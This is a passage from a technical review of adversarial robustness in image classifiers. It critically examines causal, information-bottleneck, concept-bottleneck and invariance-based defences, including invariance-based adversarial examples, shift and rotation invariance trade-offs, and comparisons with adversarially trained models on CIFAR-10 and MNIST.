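$$y_{r_i} - y_{r_j} = w_{xy}\,(x_{r_i} - x_{r_j}).$$

The ratio of the two differences gives $w_{xy}$, the effect of the feature alone. During training, CausalIB calculates this ratio for each noise sample and penalises variation among the ratios.

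The penalty doesn't clearly have the effect claimed for it in the causal argument. In the linear model, the ratio is constant no matter how fragile the feature is, so a classifier that relied entirely on a fragile feature would incur no penalty. In a real network, the ratios differ when the output responds to noise in a curved or irregular way. The penalty therefore mainly encourages an even response near each code. This may well help against attacks, but through smoothness rather than causality. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a linear causal model cannot accurately describe a highly nonlinear network.

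They report these accuracies, in percent, on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255 for models trained without attacked images. AlexNet is an early convolutional network.

| Network and method | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, no defence | 88.06 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| AlexNet, VIB | 91.93 | 22.81 | 18.60 |
| AlexNet, CausalIB | 91.76 | 35.89 | 28.70 |
| WideResNet, no defence | 92.28 | 2.59 | 0.00 |
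| WideResNet, VIB | 92.45 | 27.38 | 26.58 |
| WideResNet, CausalIB | 92.66 | 43.05 | 34.66 |

Under AutoAttack, the undefended networks lose all their accuracy, as expected, and CausalIB keeps between a quarter and a third. This is better evidence than the Carlini–Wagner table of Zhu and colleagues. CausalIB's accuracy is seven or eight points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so testing with PGD alone overstated its robustness.

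Hua and colleagues list four checks to rule out gradient masking, but two of them are the same, that PGD lowers accuracy more than the weaker FGSM does. CausalIB passes another check, that accuracy falls to chance when the attacker may change the image without limit.

The remaining check is that black-box attacks should do less damage than white-box ones. On the AlexNet version of CausalIB, white-box PGD left 35.89% accuracy and black-box PGD left 36.02%, a gap well within the reported variation. Knowing the weights gave the attacker almost no advantage, which could mean that the black-box attacker used a very similar network or that CausalIB's gradients were not much use. Against VIB, black-box FGSM did more damage than white-box FGSM, leaving 39.4% accuracy rather than 41.9%.

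The paper's "adaptive attack" is Carlini and Wagner's standard attack with 20 steps, not one designed for CausalIB. Its MNIST results are uninformative because it left an undefended network with 88.9% accuracy, although PGD had reduced the same network's accuracy to zero. The MNIST results for AutoAttack are also uninformative. CausalIB kept 95.1% accuracy, but the perturbation limit was 8/255, about a tenth of the usual 0.3, and even the undefended network kept 56.0%.

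Because VIB encoders are random, the most important missing test is an attack that averages its gradients over the noise. Hua and colleagues list the four standard attacks in AutoAttack and do not mention averaging. Korshunova and colleagues had already found that VIB's apparent gains on MNIST disappeared when they added restarts to the attack, so the 28.7% and 34.66% may also drop under a stronger attack.

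Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they measured how each component affects robustness. On MNIST with perturbations limited to 50/255, accuracy under PGD was 0% with neither penalty, 16.9% with only the causal penalty, 39.0% with only the bottleneck and 53.7% with both. In this test, both penalties helped, but the bottleneck helped more. The weights need careful tuning, because raising the causal weight from 0.05 to 1 cut accuracy with both penalties to 20.5%.

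### Modelling the nuisance

The methods so far keep the classifier away from the nuisance. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, take the opposite approach and use the nuisance to explain the image. Their model, Deep CAMA, treats an image $x$ as the joint effect of its label $y$, a manipulation $m$ such as a shift, and other causes $z$ such as writing style:

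$$p(x,y,z,m) = p(m)\,p(z)\,p(y)\,p(x|y,z,m).$$

Unlike an ordinary classifier, which maps an image to a label, Deep CAMA tries each label in turn and estimates how well it accounts for the image when combined with a suitable manipulation $m$ and style. For example, a 7 near the edge of the frame is unlikely if the model assumes the digit is centred, but plausible if it allows for a shift. The model then uses Bayes' rule to convert these estimates into class probabilities. During training on clean images, $m$ is fixed at zero, which leaves it free to describe changes that appear later.

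At test time, Deep CAMA can also adapt to a new manipulation without labels. It retrains only the parts of the network that depend on $m$ to fit the new images better, and leaves the parts that describe digits and style unchanged. A model trained on clean MNIST classified shifted digits only slightly better than an ordinary network before this step, but clearly better after it. Adapting to horizontal shifts also helped with vertical ones, whereas adding one kind of shift to an ordinary network's training data made it worse at handling the other.

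This adaptation works because many test images share the same shift. PGD computes a different pattern for each image, so one altered image provides much less information about the next. An attacker who knows about the adaptation could also include it in the attack.

Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, rebuilt Deep CAMA and attacked it without test-time adaptation. On MNIST, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to an average of 81.8% over seven attacks. The CIFAR-10 version classified only 35.1% of clean images and 23.3% of attacked ones correctly. It kept a larger share of its accuracy than most networks do, but its clean accuracy was already low. The model also draws random samples of $m$ and $z$ for each prediction, which can make gradients noisy, and none of the seven attacks was designed to handle that noise.

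### Does better separation bring more resistance?

Ness and colleagues tested this directly by comparing Deep CAMA with three other models that separate a "causal" signal, used for prediction, from a "confounder" signal for everything else. They trained each model on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which gave twelve networks. They measured separation as one minus the distance correlation between the two signals. Distance correlation is zero only when two quantities are independent, so a score of 1 means the signals are independent.

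Networks that separated class factors from nuisance factors better lost less accuracy under attack, with a correlation of $-0.820$ ($p = 0.001$) between separation and accuracy loss. Ness and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal separation helps. But the correlation between separation and accuracy under attack was only 0.429 and not statistically significant.

These two results differ largely because a network's accuracy cannot drop by more than its accuracy on clean images. Deep CAMA had the best separation and the smallest drops on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but also by far the lowest clean accuracy on both. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 15.2%, so it could lose at most 15.2 points.

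Two of the other models, CausalAdv and DICE, included PGD-attacked images in their training. They had the highest accuracy under attack on all three datasets, but adversarial training would explain that with or without separation. The last model, CaaM, had no such training and was built to recognise objects in unusual settings. It had the worst separation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the largest drop in accuracy on all three datasets, from 83.6% to 4.5% on CIFAR-10. Leaving out its three networks weakens the correlation from $-0.82$ to about $-0.48$, which is not significant with the remaining nine.

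In one training run, with DICE on CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD eventually fell even as separation kept rising. Ness and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause, and acknowledge that four models and three fairly simple datasets cannot settle the question. Isolating the effect of separation would require training one model to several levels of separation, with the same clean accuracy and no attacked images.

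### Bottlenecks made of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model separates class factors from nuisance factors by using properties that people have chosen. It first scores an image on these properties, such as "curved beak" or "striped wing", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. This should keep other patterns, including most fragile ones, from affecting the prediction, but an ordinary network computes the scores from the pixels, and an attacker can try to alter an image to raise its "curved beak" score when it shows no curved beak.

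Earlier studies disagreed about whether concept bottlenecks are robust. Sinha and colleagues (2023) found that small changes easily altered the concept scores, while Rasheed and colleagues (2024) found that concept bottlenecks were more accurate than ordinary networks under weak to moderate attacks. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute the disagreement to the studies' use of different kinds of changes and different measures of robustness.

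They used an image generator to change pictures in two ways. They either added a small random shift to the generator's input, which alters the whole picture slightly, or switched chosen concepts on or off before generating the picture. On bird photographs, the concept model's predictions changed more often than a standard classifier's at every strength of both changes, but only the difference for five switched concepts was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On a simpler dataset of ten everyday classes, both models' predictions almost never changed. The named concepts gave no general advantage, even though these random changes are a much gentler test than an attacker's search.

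Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculates how far the concept scores would have to move to change the class. If the last layer is linear, with weights $w_y$ for the true class and $w_t$ for a rival, the shortest change that makes them tie has length

$$\frac{\text{lead of the true class}}{\|w_t - w_y\|}.$$

For a model trained on 15 bird species with 312 concepts, the average distance was 0.46. Sridhar then added a penalty on shorter distances and reports that the average rose to over 4,200, while accuracy fell by at most 2.2%.

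The formula that gives 4,200 cannot be measuring the smallest change that alters the model's answer. Each concept score lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 scores can be at most $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, apart. If the model assigns any other bird to a different species, switching to that bird's scores changes the answer, so the smallest change is at most 17.7.

Even a long distance in concept space protects the model only if small pixel changes cannot move the concept scores far. Sridhar proves that a concept change of length $d$ requires a pixel change of at least $d/L$, where $L$ is the most the scores can move per unit of pixel change. The bound is correct, but $L$ can be very large for an ordinary network, and Sridhar reports distances only in concept space.

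## Can invariance itself make a classifier easier to fool?

The defences described so far mostly fail because small changes to the image still change the prediction. A classifier can also fail by ignoring a change that matters. If someone redraws a 3 as a 5 and the network still returns "3", it has discarded information that identifies the digit. Training a network to ignore more changes could make this mistake more common, and in some cases it also makes ordinary small perturbations more effective.

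### Too sensitive and too invariant

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that deep networks respond to changes they should ignore and also ignore changes they should respond to. Let $o(x)$ be the true label of an image, as a person would give it, and let $G(x)$ be the output of the network at some chosen point, such as its logits. An image $x^*$ is an invariance-based adversarial example for $x$ if

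$$G(x^*) = G(x) \quad\text{but}\quad o(x^*) \neq o(x).$$

The network's output stays the same even though the true label has changed, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

If the size of the change is unlimited, the same image can be both an invariance-based and an ordinary adversarial example. Suppose a network classifies an image of a 5 as a 3. The image is an invariance-based example if an attacker made it by redrawing a 3 as a 5, and an ordinary one if the attacker made it by altering a 5 that the network had classified correctly.

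Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that must tell which of two spheres, with radii of 1 and 10, a point in 100 dimensions lies on. The classifier calculates the point's distance from the centre but leaves out the last coordinate. For a random point, that coordinate contributes only about 1% of the squared distance, so the classifier still got every test point right. But changing the last coordinate of a point on the inner sphere to about 9.95 moves the point to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's answer.

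### Swapping the part that the classifier ignores

An ordinary network loses information at many layers, which makes it hard to see what it has discarded. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that loses no information until its last step. Each layer splits its input into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and replaces $b$ with $b + g(a)$, where $g$ can be any small network. Since $a$ is unchanged, one can recover $b$ by subtracting $g(a)$. Running every layer backwards recovers the image exactly.

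The output therefore has as many numbers as the image has pixel values. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers serve as the logits, $z_s$. The classifier never uses the rest, $z_n$, which Jacobsen and colleagues call the nuisance variables. The network's error on ImageNet was 29.5%, against 30.4% for a ResNet-18 and 24.7% for a ResNet-50, so its accuracy was similar to that of smaller standard networks.

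To attack it, they passed two images, A and B, through the network, combined the logits of A with the nuisance variables of B, and ran the network backwards:

$$x^* = F^{-1}\big(z_s^A,\, z_n^B\big).$$

The resulting image looked like image B but had exactly the same 1,000 logits as image A. The method needs no search, and it could combine the logits of nearly any image with the visible content of any other.

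To check that this was not specific to invertible networks, they also attacked a standard ResNet-152. They started from one image and adjusted its pixels over 3,000 gradient steps to reduce the average squared difference between its logits and those of another image. The logits ended up nearly the same, though the adjusted image still showed its original content. This is weaker evidence of excessive invariance, because the procedure is also an ordinary targeted attack with no limit on how much the image can change, and it would also succeed against a network that was merely too sensitive.

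On MNIST, Jacobsen and colleagues tested how much the nuisance variables, the outputs that the invertible network did not use for classification, revealed about the digit. The logits gave the wrong digit for 0.39% of test images, and a new classifier trained only on the nuisance variables was wrong for 0.34%. The nuisance variables therefore contained enough information to identify the digit as accurately as the logits did.

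They blame the cross-entropy loss. Once the logits predict the label, the loss doesn't push the network to use other evidence for it. Achille and Soatto's sufficiency condition doesn't help either, because a representation can meet it by recording one reliable clue and ignoring the others. An information bottleneck also penalizes any information beyond what is needed to predict the label, so it doesn't reward keeping a second clue as a backup.

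### Taking the class out of the ignored part

Jacobsen and colleagues' remedy is to train the network so that the nuisance variables contain nothing about the class. A second network, the nuisance classifier, tries to predict the label from $z_n$, and the main network tries to make it fail. Writing $q_\theta$ for the class probabilities from the logits and $r_\phi$ for those from the nuisance classifier, the independence cross-entropy loss is

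$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\theta(y|z_s) + \log r_\phi(y|z_n)\big].$$

This method reverses the roles in adversarial invariance learning by hiding the label from the nuisance code, whereas the methods in the previous section hide the nuisance from the predictive code. In practice, the training objective also includes a third term that makes training more stable and encourages $z_s$ and $z_n$ to be independent.

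Because the network is invertible, $z_s$ and $z_n$ together hold all the information in the image, and the chain rule gives

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s|z_n).$$

If training reduces $I(y;z_n)$ to zero, the logits have to account for everything the image reveals about the label. Jacobsen and colleagues' theorem extends this to images from a shifted distribution, under two assumptions about the shift:

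- It doesn't make the nuisance variables more informative about the label than they were in training.
- On the shifted images, knowing $z_n$ doesn't make $z_s$ more informative: $I(y;z_s|z_n) \le I(y;z_s)$. This excludes cases where the label is readable only from both parts together.

The nuisance variables start with no information about the label and the shift adds none, so $I(y;x) = I(y;z_s|z_n) \le I(y;z_s)$ on the shifted images. The logits cannot contain more information about the label than the image does, so $I(y;x) = I(y;z_s)$.

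The published theorem goes further and equates the information in the logits after the shift with the information in the original training images, which cannot be right in general. If the shift replaced every image with random noise, both assumptions would hold, but the logits would contain no information about the label. The proof shows only that the logits retain whatever label information survives in the shifted images.

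Even the corrected theorem offers little protection against an attacker, because information about the label is useful only if the classifier interprets it correctly. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the attack made the average of the weak features point to the wrong class almost every time. The average still had the same mutual information with the label, since reversing its prediction would give the right class almost every time. An attacker who knows the true label can also choose perturbations that add information about it to $z_n$, which would violate the first assumption.

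The training partly worked. On MNIST, swapping nuisance variables between images now changed a digit's style but not its identity, and test error stayed about the same, at 0.38%. The error of a classifier trained on the nuisance variables rose from 0.34% to 27.7%. Jacobsen and colleagues say that the training removed most of the label information, but guessing would give an error of about 90%. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to uncertainty, an error of 27.7% over ten equally common classes means that $z_n$ still held at least 1.6 of the label's 3.3 bits, while the theorem requires it to hold none.

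They also tested the loss on two altered versions of MNIST. In one, the position of a single bright pixel at the edge of each training image revealed the class, but the test images had no such pixel. In the other, each class had its own type of background texture in training, but the test images paired digits with textures at random. The figures are test errors in percent.

| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
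|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80 | 87.83 |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09 | 73.71 |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.73 | 59.99 |

Jacobsen and colleagues report improvements of about 38 and 28 percentage points, but these compare the new method with the ResNet. Changing only the loss improved the invertible network by about 22 and 14 points, which is still a large effect for images in which the digit is untouched. Jacobsen and colleagues didn't run a small-perturbation attack on the new networks or try the loss on photographs, so these results don't show whether the new loss makes a network more robust in the usual sense.

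### Robust to changes that alter the label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, add a size limit $\varepsilon$ to the definition of an invariance-based example. They also require that people recognise the altered image as a member of another class. Without the size limit, such examples are trivial to find, because one ordinary 3 that a network misclassifies as an 8 would count as an example for every 8 the network classifies correctly.

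For an image $x$, let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that turns it into an image of another class. A model that is robust to all changes up to some $\varepsilon$ larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ must give the altered image its old label, which is now wrong. This still counts as a success in robust accuracy, which is measured against the original image's label. Choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$ avoids the mistake but may leave the model vulnerable to larger changes that people would ignore.

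The only way to avoid this choice is to use a distance under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification problem, because with it one could keep a single example of each class and label any new image by the nearest example.

Pixel distance does not reliably measure how much an image's content has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, an $\ell_2$ change of 19, yet random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that ignored every change of that size would miss the pineapple.

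They tested how much this matters on MNIST, the one dataset where models had become robust to large perturbations. Their automated $\ell_\infty$ attack works in three steps:

1. Take training digits from other classes and rotate, shift, shear and resize them slightly.
2. Find the transformed digit closest to the image under attack.
3. Move each pixel of the image towards that digit, as far as the limit allows.

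One author also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Limit on each pixel | Automated attack | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

With a limit of 0.3 on MNIST, the digits stay legible, but about one in five becomes a different digit. These results weaken the usual argument for that limit, which is legibility.

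The clearest case is a 2019 model mathematically guaranteed to keep the same answer on at least 87% of test digits when each pixel changes by up to 0.4. On 100 images from the automated attack at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the answer it guarantees becomes wrong when the changes make people see a different digit.

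This problem affects any method that achieves robustness within a badly chosen limit, including adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks against PGD with limits from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with higher limits agreed less often with people about digits whose label had changed. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

The comparison includes only the images that people relabelled, at most a few dozen for each $\ell_\infty$ setting. The undefended network also did badly, agreeing with people on 33% of these images at a limit of 0.3 and 51% at 0.4, compared with 0% and 16% for a network trained against PGD at 0.3.

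The evidence for colour photographs concerns larger changes than the usual benchmark limit of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. High robust accuracy at 8/255 is less likely to mean that a model ignores real changes of class. On MNIST, however, Tramèr and colleagues found no limit low enough to avoid the effect.

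A model can learn to be too robust because standard datasets contain what Tramèr and colleagues call overly robust features. These are the counterpart of the non-robust features found by Ilyas and colleagues. For example, an 8 in MNIST tends to have many bright pixels. Counting them predicts the class fairly well, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel, but a person wouldn't accept the count as a definition of an 8.

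In their simplified model, one feature equals $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, and its sign is the true label. A second feature equals $+1$ or $-1$ and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but collecting and cleaning the dataset has made its sign match the label, say, 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second feature has 99% robust accuracy against changes of up to 0.99. But changing the first feature by more than 0.5 can reverse the true label without changing the classifier's prediction.

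In this example, discarding a nuisance factor would fix the problem, because randomising the second feature during training would make it useless and force the network to rely on the first. Tramèr and colleagues tried the equivalent on MNIST by training networks against small rotations and shifts combined with pixel changes. These networks' labels matched people's more often than those of networks trained against pixel changes alone, but when training allowed large changes, they still did worse than the undefended network.

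Adversarial training may also reduce the kind of failure that Jacobsen and colleagues found inside networks. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that two images of different classes with similar logits are hard to find for an adversarially trained model but easy to find for an ordinary one. The two findings are compatible, since a model's logits can reflect a change of class without shifting enough to alter its final answer.

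### One bright dot and one dark dot

So far, the harm has come from ignoring changes that matter, but ignoring an irrelevant change can also do harm. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) show this in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, using a problem in which each class has a single training image. One image has a white dot on a grey background, and the other has a black dot in the same place. Each image has $d$ pixels, where grey is 0, white is $+1$ and black is $-1$.

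A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are unconstrained, the best ones are zero everywhere except at the pixel with the dot. Turning that pixel grey brings either image to the decision boundary, so the $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary, or margin, is 1.

Now suppose the classifier must give the same answer wherever the dot appears. The shifts here are circular, so whatever leaves one edge of the image comes back at the opposite edge. No pixel can be special any more, so the best weights are all equal, and the classifier just adds up the pixels. The white-dot image has a sum of 1. Darkening every pixel by $1/d$ brings the sum to zero, and the $\ell_2$ size of that change is

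$$\sqrt{d \cdot \frac{1}{d^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

For an image the size of an MNIST digit, $d = 784$ and the margin is 0.036, so each pixel changes by only 0.0013. The attacked image still shows an obvious white dot, but with any further darkening the classifier classifies the dot as black.

Singla and colleagues prove that this holds for linear classifiers in general. If one adds up all $d$ shifted copies of an image, every pixel of the total equals the sum of the original pixels. A linear classifier's average score over all the shifts therefore depends only on the image's brightness. Since a shift-invariant classifier has to classify every shifted copy correctly, it can separate the classes only by brightness, and the gap in brightness between them limits its margin.

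However, most of the drop in margin in the dot example comes from linearity. Another shift-invariant rule adds the brightest pixel value to the darkest and answers "white" if the sum is positive. The smallest change that fools it on the white-dot image is to dim the dot to 0.5 and darken one other pixel to $-0.5$, a change of about 0.71, however large the image is. No shift-invariant classifier can give both classes a larger margin, because a white dot in one place and a black dot in another are only $\sqrt2$ apart. Shift invariance alone therefore lowers the best possible margin from 1 to 0.71, and the linear boundary accounts for the rest of the drop to 0.036.

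Singla and colleagues prove that certain infinitely wide neural networks don't learn the better rule, even though neural networks are not linear and could in principle learn it. A fully connected network, in which every unit has a separate weight for each pixel, learns a linear boundary with a margin of 1. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position and averages the results, learns to add up the pixels. Real networks trained on the two images behaved similarly. Fooling the fully connected one took a change of nearly 1, and fooling the convolutional one took about $1/\sqrt d$.

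### Shift invariance in trained networks

Singla and colleagues then looked for the same effect in two real datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On both, fully connected networks were about as accurate on clean images as fully shift-invariant convolutional networks, and more robust to PGD attacks.

A more controlled experiment used MNIST networks with the same 1,000 filters, each as large as the image, and varied only the circular padding around the image. Without padding, the network is equivalent to a fully connected one. Adding padding lets the filters slide over more positions, which makes the network more shift-invariant. The share of images that kept their predicted label after a random shift rose from 18% with no padding to 98% with the most, while robustness to PGD attacks fell.

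Comparisons between standard designs also link greater shift invariance to lower robustness, but they are harder to interpret because the networks also differ in size, layers and accuracy. On ImageNet, the older AlexNet kept its answer after a shift 78% of the time, compared with over 85% for the other convolutional networks, and it was more robust than they were. Two vision transformers, which have no built-in shift invariance, kept their answers 78% and 84% of the time and were more robust than two ResNets, which did so 87% and 88% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the less shift-invariant networks were less accurate on clean images, but their accuracy fell more slowly as the attack grew stronger.

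All the PGD attacks used ten steps and a single random start, which is a weak test compared with AutoAttack. Part of the difference between designs may therefore come from how easy their gradients were to follow. The dot example doesn't have this problem, since the margin of a linear classifier can be calculated from its weights.

Another experiment shows that shift invariance can also make a network more robust. Singla and colleagues made two artificial datasets of signals with 2,000 values each. The signals in one pointed in random directions at right angles to each other, and those in the other were sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies for one class and even frequencies for the other. The figures are the average $\ell_2$ change needed to fool each network, so higher is better.

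| Signals and network | 50 per class | 100 per class | 200 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

A shifted random signal points in a new direction, so a network that has to recognise every shift must fit far more varied data. Shifting a sine wave, however, only mixes the sine and cosine waves of the same frequency, which were already in the dataset. For the waves, the shift-invariant network was two to three times as hard to fool as the fully connected one.

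Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that shift invariance makes a classifier easier to fool when it brings the classes closer together. In a further test with fully connected networks, they widened the gap between the classes by adding a shared component to all the signals of each class. With 200 signals per class, the change needed to fool the network rose from 0.060 to 0.170, nearly the same as with 50 signals. The gap between classes thus predicted robustness better than the variety of the data.

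### Rotations against pixel changes

Designers can build networks to handle other transformations besides shifts, such as rotations. A layer is equivariant to rotation if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way, so the network preserves information about orientation without learning each pattern again at every angle. Averaging over the orientations at the end makes the final answer invariant. Group-equivariant convolutional networks are equivariant to a chosen set of rotations because they share weights between rotated copies of each filter.

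Equivariant networks help against the transformations they are designed for. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found them significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than regular networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But as Robey points out, researchers have largely designed a new equivariant architecture for each transformation or related set of transformations. An attacker who changes individual pixels is not restricted to those transformations.

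Resistance to rotations and shifts also has to be measured differently. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that gradient-based attacks work well for small pixel changes but do not reliably find the worst rotation or shift. A network that withstands PGD over rotation angles may therefore still fail at an angle PGD missed.

Robustness to pixel changes doesn't carry over to rotations and shifts. *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement and the Relationship Between Low- and High-Dimensional Adversarial Attacks* (2020) used the "robust dataset" of Ilyas and colleagues, who had removed most of the fragile features from the images. Classifiers trained on it, including those with equivariant designs, coped worse with spatial attacks than classifiers trained on the original images.

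Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, argue that robustness to spatial transformations such as rotation trades off against robustness to adversarial attack. They first note that a network whose answers never change when an image is rotated is exactly as vulnerable on rotated images as on upright ones, because rotating an attacked image gives an equally effective attack on the rotated original. Perfect invariance therefore neither helps nor hurts by itself. Real networks are only approximately invariant, and for them the effect of invariance on vulnerability has to be proved or measured.

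Their proof uses a variation on the problem from Tsipras and colleagues. One strong feature matches the label with probability $p$ and stays in place when the image rotates. There are also $d$ weak features with means of $\pm 2/\sqrt d$, arranged in a fixed pattern that rotation moves around. The attacker can change every feature by up to $4/\sqrt d$, enough to reverse all the weak ones. If a classifier's accuracy on randomly rotated inputs is at least $1-\eta$, its accuracy under attack is at most

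$$1 - \frac{(1-p)(1-\eta)}{p}.$$

When $p$ is close to one half, the strong feature is useless, and a classifier with 97% accuracy on rotated inputs can have at most about 3% accuracy under attack. But if $p$ is 0.95, a classifier that reads only the strong feature has 95% accuracy on both rotated and attacked inputs. Kamath and colleagues' conclusion that both accuracies cannot be high at once therefore holds only when there is no reliable robust feature. In that case, robustness conflicts with ordinary accuracy even without rotation. Their *Supplementary Material* gives a bound that depends on the size of the rotation, but they interpret it for $p$ near one half and accuracy under attack near 100%, which the same proof shows cannot occur together.

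Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary and group-equivariant networks on images rotated by progressively larger random angles. The networks became more invariant to rotation, but PGD attacks fooled them more often and their average distance to the decision boundary shrank. Adversarial training with progressively larger perturbation limits made networks more robust to PGD but less invariant to rotation. The pattern appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

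For one convolutional network, VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the reported accuracies are percentages on unaltered images, randomly rotated images, and upright images attacked with PGD at a limit of 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered | Rotated | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89 | 33.99 | 0.05 |
| On rotated images | 85.00 | 83.78 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 80.08 | 33.07 | 44.88 |
| Adversarial, on rotated images | 54.60 | 53.69 | 32.79 |
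| Adversarial, then on rotated images | 85.46 | 83.99 | 0.00 |
| On rotated images, then adversarial | 81.03 | 33.19 | 45.80 |
| On rotated images, then both, gradually | 66.58 | 63.04 | 37.16 |

Training on rotated images raised accuracy on them by 50 points but gave no protection against PGD. It could hardly have lowered robust accuracy at this perturbation limit, because the ordinary network had almost none. The drop that Kamath and colleagues report for networks without adversarial training appears at smaller limits, such as 2/255.

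Adding rotations to adversarial training cut accuracy under PGD from 44.9% to 32.8%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell even more, from 80.1% to 54.6%. The network trained with rotations therefore kept 60% of its clean accuracy under attack, slightly more than the 56% kept without them. This suggests that the combined task was too hard for the network or the training schedule, not that rotation invariance made the network's decisions more fragile. Using 100 PGD steps instead of ten hardly changed the result with rotations, so a failure of the attack is a less likely explanation, though Kamath and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

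Training for one property after the other didn't work, because the network lost whatever it had learned first. Kamath and colleagues got a better balance by increasing the rotation angle and the perturbation limit together in stages. When they first trained the network on rotated images, this schedule raised all three accuracies above those from adversarial training on rotated images at full strength. Some of the apparent trade-off therefore came from how they trained the network. But the improved network was still 26 points less accurate on unaltered images than one with ordinary training, and its protection against PGD still came from training on attacked images.

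## How do the gains compare with adversarial training?

Adversarial training also teaches a network to ignore certain changes, but it trains against the worst case in a set chosen in advance, such as all changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Bottlenecks and split representations instead remove information on average over the data distribution. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compare adversarial training to convolutional layers, which designers introduced to make networks ignore shifts in position. In both cases, people decide which changes shouldn't matter and build that decision into the model.

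### What robust models learn

Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with and without adversarial training, on ImageNet and on its version with nine broad classes. The attacks in training had an $\ell_2$ limit. They then studied the representation $R(x)$, the list of numbers just before the class scores, by taking two unrelated images $x_1$ and $x_2$ and changing the first to match the representation of the second:

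$$\min_\delta \; \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2.$$

With an ordinary network, the search produced an image that still looked like $x_1$ but had almost the same representation as $x_2$, whereas with an adversarially trained network the image came to resemble $x_2$, even when the search started from random noise. Engstrom and colleagues also limited the size of $\delta$. A small change brought the ordinary network's representation close to the target, but the robust network required a change much larger than any used in its training.

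Reconstructions from the robust representation also resembled the original images when those images came from classes absent from the training data. A representation that kept only the label could not allow this, because nine equally common classes take just 3.2 bits and every dog would get the same code. The adversarially trained representation therefore holds a great deal of information beyond the label.

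This fits poorly with the idea that a network becomes robust by discarding everything except the class. The ordinary representation may contain as much information about the image as the robust one, but tiny pixel changes can move it almost anywhere, while they move the robust one less. Most of this evidence is pictures judged by eye, though the measurements of distance are consistent with it.

### Standings on CIFAR-10

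RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) uses two leading CIFAR-10 entries from the leaderboard as reference points. Both are adversarially trained models from 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues' model has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and Amini and colleagues' has 75.28%.

The table compares these with earlier models, with the invariance methods that have been tested against a strong set of attacks, and with two newer defences that use randomness at test time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations. All other figures are percentages at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, and a dash marks a missing figure.

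| Method | Attacked images in training | No attack | Under attack | Attack | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet | No | 92.28 | 0.00 | AutoAttack | – |
| CEB, best run | No | over 90 | 15.8 | Three strong attacks | – |
| CausalIB, WideResNet | No | 92.66 | 34.66 | AutoAttack | – |
| Mądry and colleagues | Yes | 87.14 | 44.04 | AutoAttack | – |
| TRADES, WideResNet | Yes | 85.66 | 52.71 | AutoAttack | – |
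| Bartoldson and colleagues | Yes | – | 73.71 | AutoAttack | $1.43 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Amini and colleagues | Yes | – | 75.28 | AutoAttack | over $10^{21}$ |
| DiffPure (purification) | No | – | 71.29 | AutoAttack, randomised version | – |
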